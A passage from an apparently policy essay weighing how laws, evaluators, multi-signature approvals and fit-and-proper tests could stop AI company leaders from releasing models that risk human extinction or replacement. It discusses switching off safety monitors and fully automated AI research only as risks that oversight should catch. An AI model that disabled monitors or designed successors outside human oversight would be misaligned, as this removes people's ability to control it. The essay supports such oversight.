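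Enforcement is also weak. In Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and they must hold 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. The rest of the public, whom the charter is also meant to protect, cannot sue. Owners can also abandon the purpose. Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024.

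Owners can't vote away a duty that Congress imposes. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A duty of care normally requires people to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It suits Judith's case well, because a court can compare her shortened tests with what a careful developer would have done. But courts usually apply such duties after somebody has been hurt, which would be too late if the harm were human extinction, so the power to block a model matters more than the right to sue over it.

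### Publishing what a company wants

Legislators could also require companies to say what future they are trying to bring about. Existing disclosure rules mostly cover methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan that would make large developers publish how they assess and reduce risks and keep their models secure. California passed its bill, SB 53, later that year, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how the state implements it to affect AI rules elsewhere.

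A company could comply with rules like these without saying whether it wants humans to stay in charge. The most useful addition would be to require companies to publish the values they train into their models, including what a model should do if human survival conflicts with another goal. Evaluators could then check the model against the document, which they couldn't do with a chief executive's stated hopes for the distant future.

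Nadia could sign a statement that her company exists to serve humanity, and nobody could prove that she didn't mean it. A law requiring such statements might also fail in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech. Judges more readily accept rules that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its test results.

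### More than one signature

A company could require several people to approve any decision to release a model, copy its files or switch off a safety monitor. If 15 per cent of senior staff accepted replacement, the highest share consistent with Critch's estimates, two approvers picked at random would both accept it about 2 per cent of the time, and three would all accept it about 0.3 per cent of the time.

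Nadia could appoint approvers who agree with her, though, and Judith's colleagues may own shares that will rise if the model comes out early. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive can't dismiss and whose pay doesn't depend on the release. The company would have to enforce the rule itself unless a law required it.

The rule is also better at preventing actions than omissions. Someone would need a second signature to switch off a monitor, but not to avoid proposing a test.

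### Evaluators inside the company

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

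Evaluators who see internal messages and unfinished tests have a good chance of catching Judith. They could also notice if Nadia kept overruling staff who wanted more time, whatever reason she gave. But evaluators who can only publish a report may embarrass a company without stopping it.

Companies that volunteer for scrutiny can also narrow or end it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for compulsory, independent audits. Three days earlier, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) had made a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and said Congress would have to pass a law to make every company accept them.

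Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have missed serious problems. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades made in London, even though a federal regulator had dozens of examiners at the bank. Working on site doesn't help examiners much if staff hide the figures or if the examiners trust the people they see every day.

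### Government approval and the three bills

The US government has some say over which models developers release. The Trump administration reportedly finalised a framework for frontier models in August 2026 without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

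Three proposals in Congress would give federal oversight a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table, drawn from Hashim and colleagues, compares the proposals as of 4 December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
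|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal or external use |
| Distinctive feature | Least prescriptive | Full licensing | Liability, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

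Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its sponsors' outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also includes incident reporting and civil penalties.

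The SAFE AI Act comes closest to protecting human control directly. Hashim and colleagues write that it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Nadia would then have to break the law to let AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not bind her until July 2028.

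The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from that month sets out how such a law could work in practice:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
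- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier, who judges at least every six months whether its precautions are good enough.
- Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.
- The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

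Both the federal Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could enforce the main rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Breaking those rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. Judith might consider that a fair price for beating a competitor to a product worth billions, so the power to suspend her model would probably worry her more.

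The July text treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", but it doesn't specify who must benefit. A verifier who accepted the wellbeing argument could count the happiness of future AIs. Courts would probably count only benefits to people, but even then a company could accept some risk of extinction if its model was expected to produce enough new medicines. A law that made human survival a fixed aim would instead set a maximum risk, whatever the benefits.

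Government approval also depends on officials who can understand what they are approving. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal testing, says that such an approval requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that with roughly five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for giving almost all the work to a new under secretary without the staff or money to do it. An earlier draft law had authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts.

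### Whether the bills examine the people in charge

The July FRONTIER text requires a private company to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. Auditors must also assess whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out its safety framework. These rules help officials identify who is responsible, but none of the bill's requirements for frameworks, audits, verification or registration tests executives' beliefs or fitness.

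The bill is stricter about the verifiers, who must show that their leaders are independent of the AI industry. This is a check for conflicts of interest, but a verifier with no financial ties to any developer could still think that AI should replace humanity.

The clause on emergency orders comes closer to restricting individuals. An order can apply to development or use by "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Commerce Secretary could apparently keep a named executive away from a model. But Nadia's essays wouldn't be enough to justify an order, because the Secretary would first have to find that the model's development or use posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and describe the acts or circumstances that caused it.

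Hashim and colleagues describe no test of executives' beliefs or fitness in the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, and the announcement from the SAFE AI Act's sponsors doesn't propose one. By these accounts, the bills would regulate the models and leave companies to choose their own leaders.

### "Fit and proper" bank directors

Bank regulators do examine leaders. In Britain, a bank can't appoint a chief executive or chair until regulators approve the candidate as a "fit and proper person". They assess the candidate's honesty, integrity, reputation, competence and financial soundness. Candidates must disclose criminal convictions, bankruptcies, regulatory investigations and dismissals, and the bank must request references from their employers of the past six years.

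Regulators consider conduct outside work if it bears on honesty. In 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority banned Jonathan Burrows, a managing director at the investment company BlackRock, from senior jobs in finance because he had repeatedly dodged train fares.

Financial regulators also consider some attitudes. British regulators ask whether a person is ready and willing to comply with their rules. The European Central Bank assesses "independence of mind", which includes the courage to challenge colleagues and resist groupthink. Both criteria concern how someone would do the job, so a candidate who thought capitalism was doomed could pass unless he also announced that he would ignore limits on lending.

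An AI regulator could use the same distinction. It could ask Nadia whether she had kept earlier safety promises, had been candid with evaluators, and would obey an order to shut down a model. If she said she would disobey because the model deserved to survive, the regulator could reject her for what she intended to do. If she promised to obey and had always kept her word, she would pass. The regulator would count Judith's record of shortened tests against her, despite her love of humanity.

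Britain also makes senior bankers personally answerable if their bank breaks a rule in the area they manage and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An equivalent rule for AI would give Judith a reason to be careful, which a fine paid by her company might not do.

The bank test can fail even when a candidate's record is easy to check. British regulators approved Paul Flowers as chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010, although he had little banking experience. Three years later the bank discovered it was £1.5 billion short of capital. AI regulators would have a harder job, because they have no long history of failed AI companies from which to learn which warning signs matter.

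Officials could also abuse a vague standard of fitness for political ends. In a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the US government, an official could decide that refusing a military contract showed poor judgement. British bankers who are refused approval can challenge the decision before an independent tribunal, and AI executives would need the same right. Even with a right of appeal, it would be safer for the law to list the relevant conduct, such as misleading an evaluator or ignoring an order to halt a model, than to let officials judge character in general.

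### Which rule catches whom

The table compares how each rule would affect the three people. It includes a belief test for comparison.

| Rule | Nadia, who prefers replacement | Omar, careful but accepts it in theory | Judith, who cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Only if she is careless | No | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| Published aims | Only if she is frank | No | No |
| Several signatures | If an independent approver refuses | No | If an independent approver refuses |
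| Embedded evaluators | If her decisions show a pattern | No | Very likely |
| Government approval | If her model fails | No | If her model fails |
| Fit and proper test | Not with a clean record | No | Yes, if regulators learn of the skipped tests |
| Belief test | Only if she is frank | Yes, if he is frank | No |

Under the conduct rules, regulators would leave Omar alone and have several ways to stop Judith. They could stop Nadia only when her preference affects something others can see. Under a belief test, Omar would lose his job for being honest, while Judith would keep hers.

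Nadia is the hardest case because she can act on her preference without breaking a rule. If she discounts extinction as the imaginary developer Clara did, she could treat a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies as a 1 per cent risk. A regulator that refused to approve anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction would hold her to the same limit as everybody else.

A risk limit works only if somebody can measure the risk. If the evidence supports any figure from 0.5 to 5 per cent, whoever chooses the figure decides whether the system is released. Congress could give that choice to an official instead of Nadia and Judith. The official's own view of human survival would then matter a great deal, though a president could probably consider it when making the appointment.
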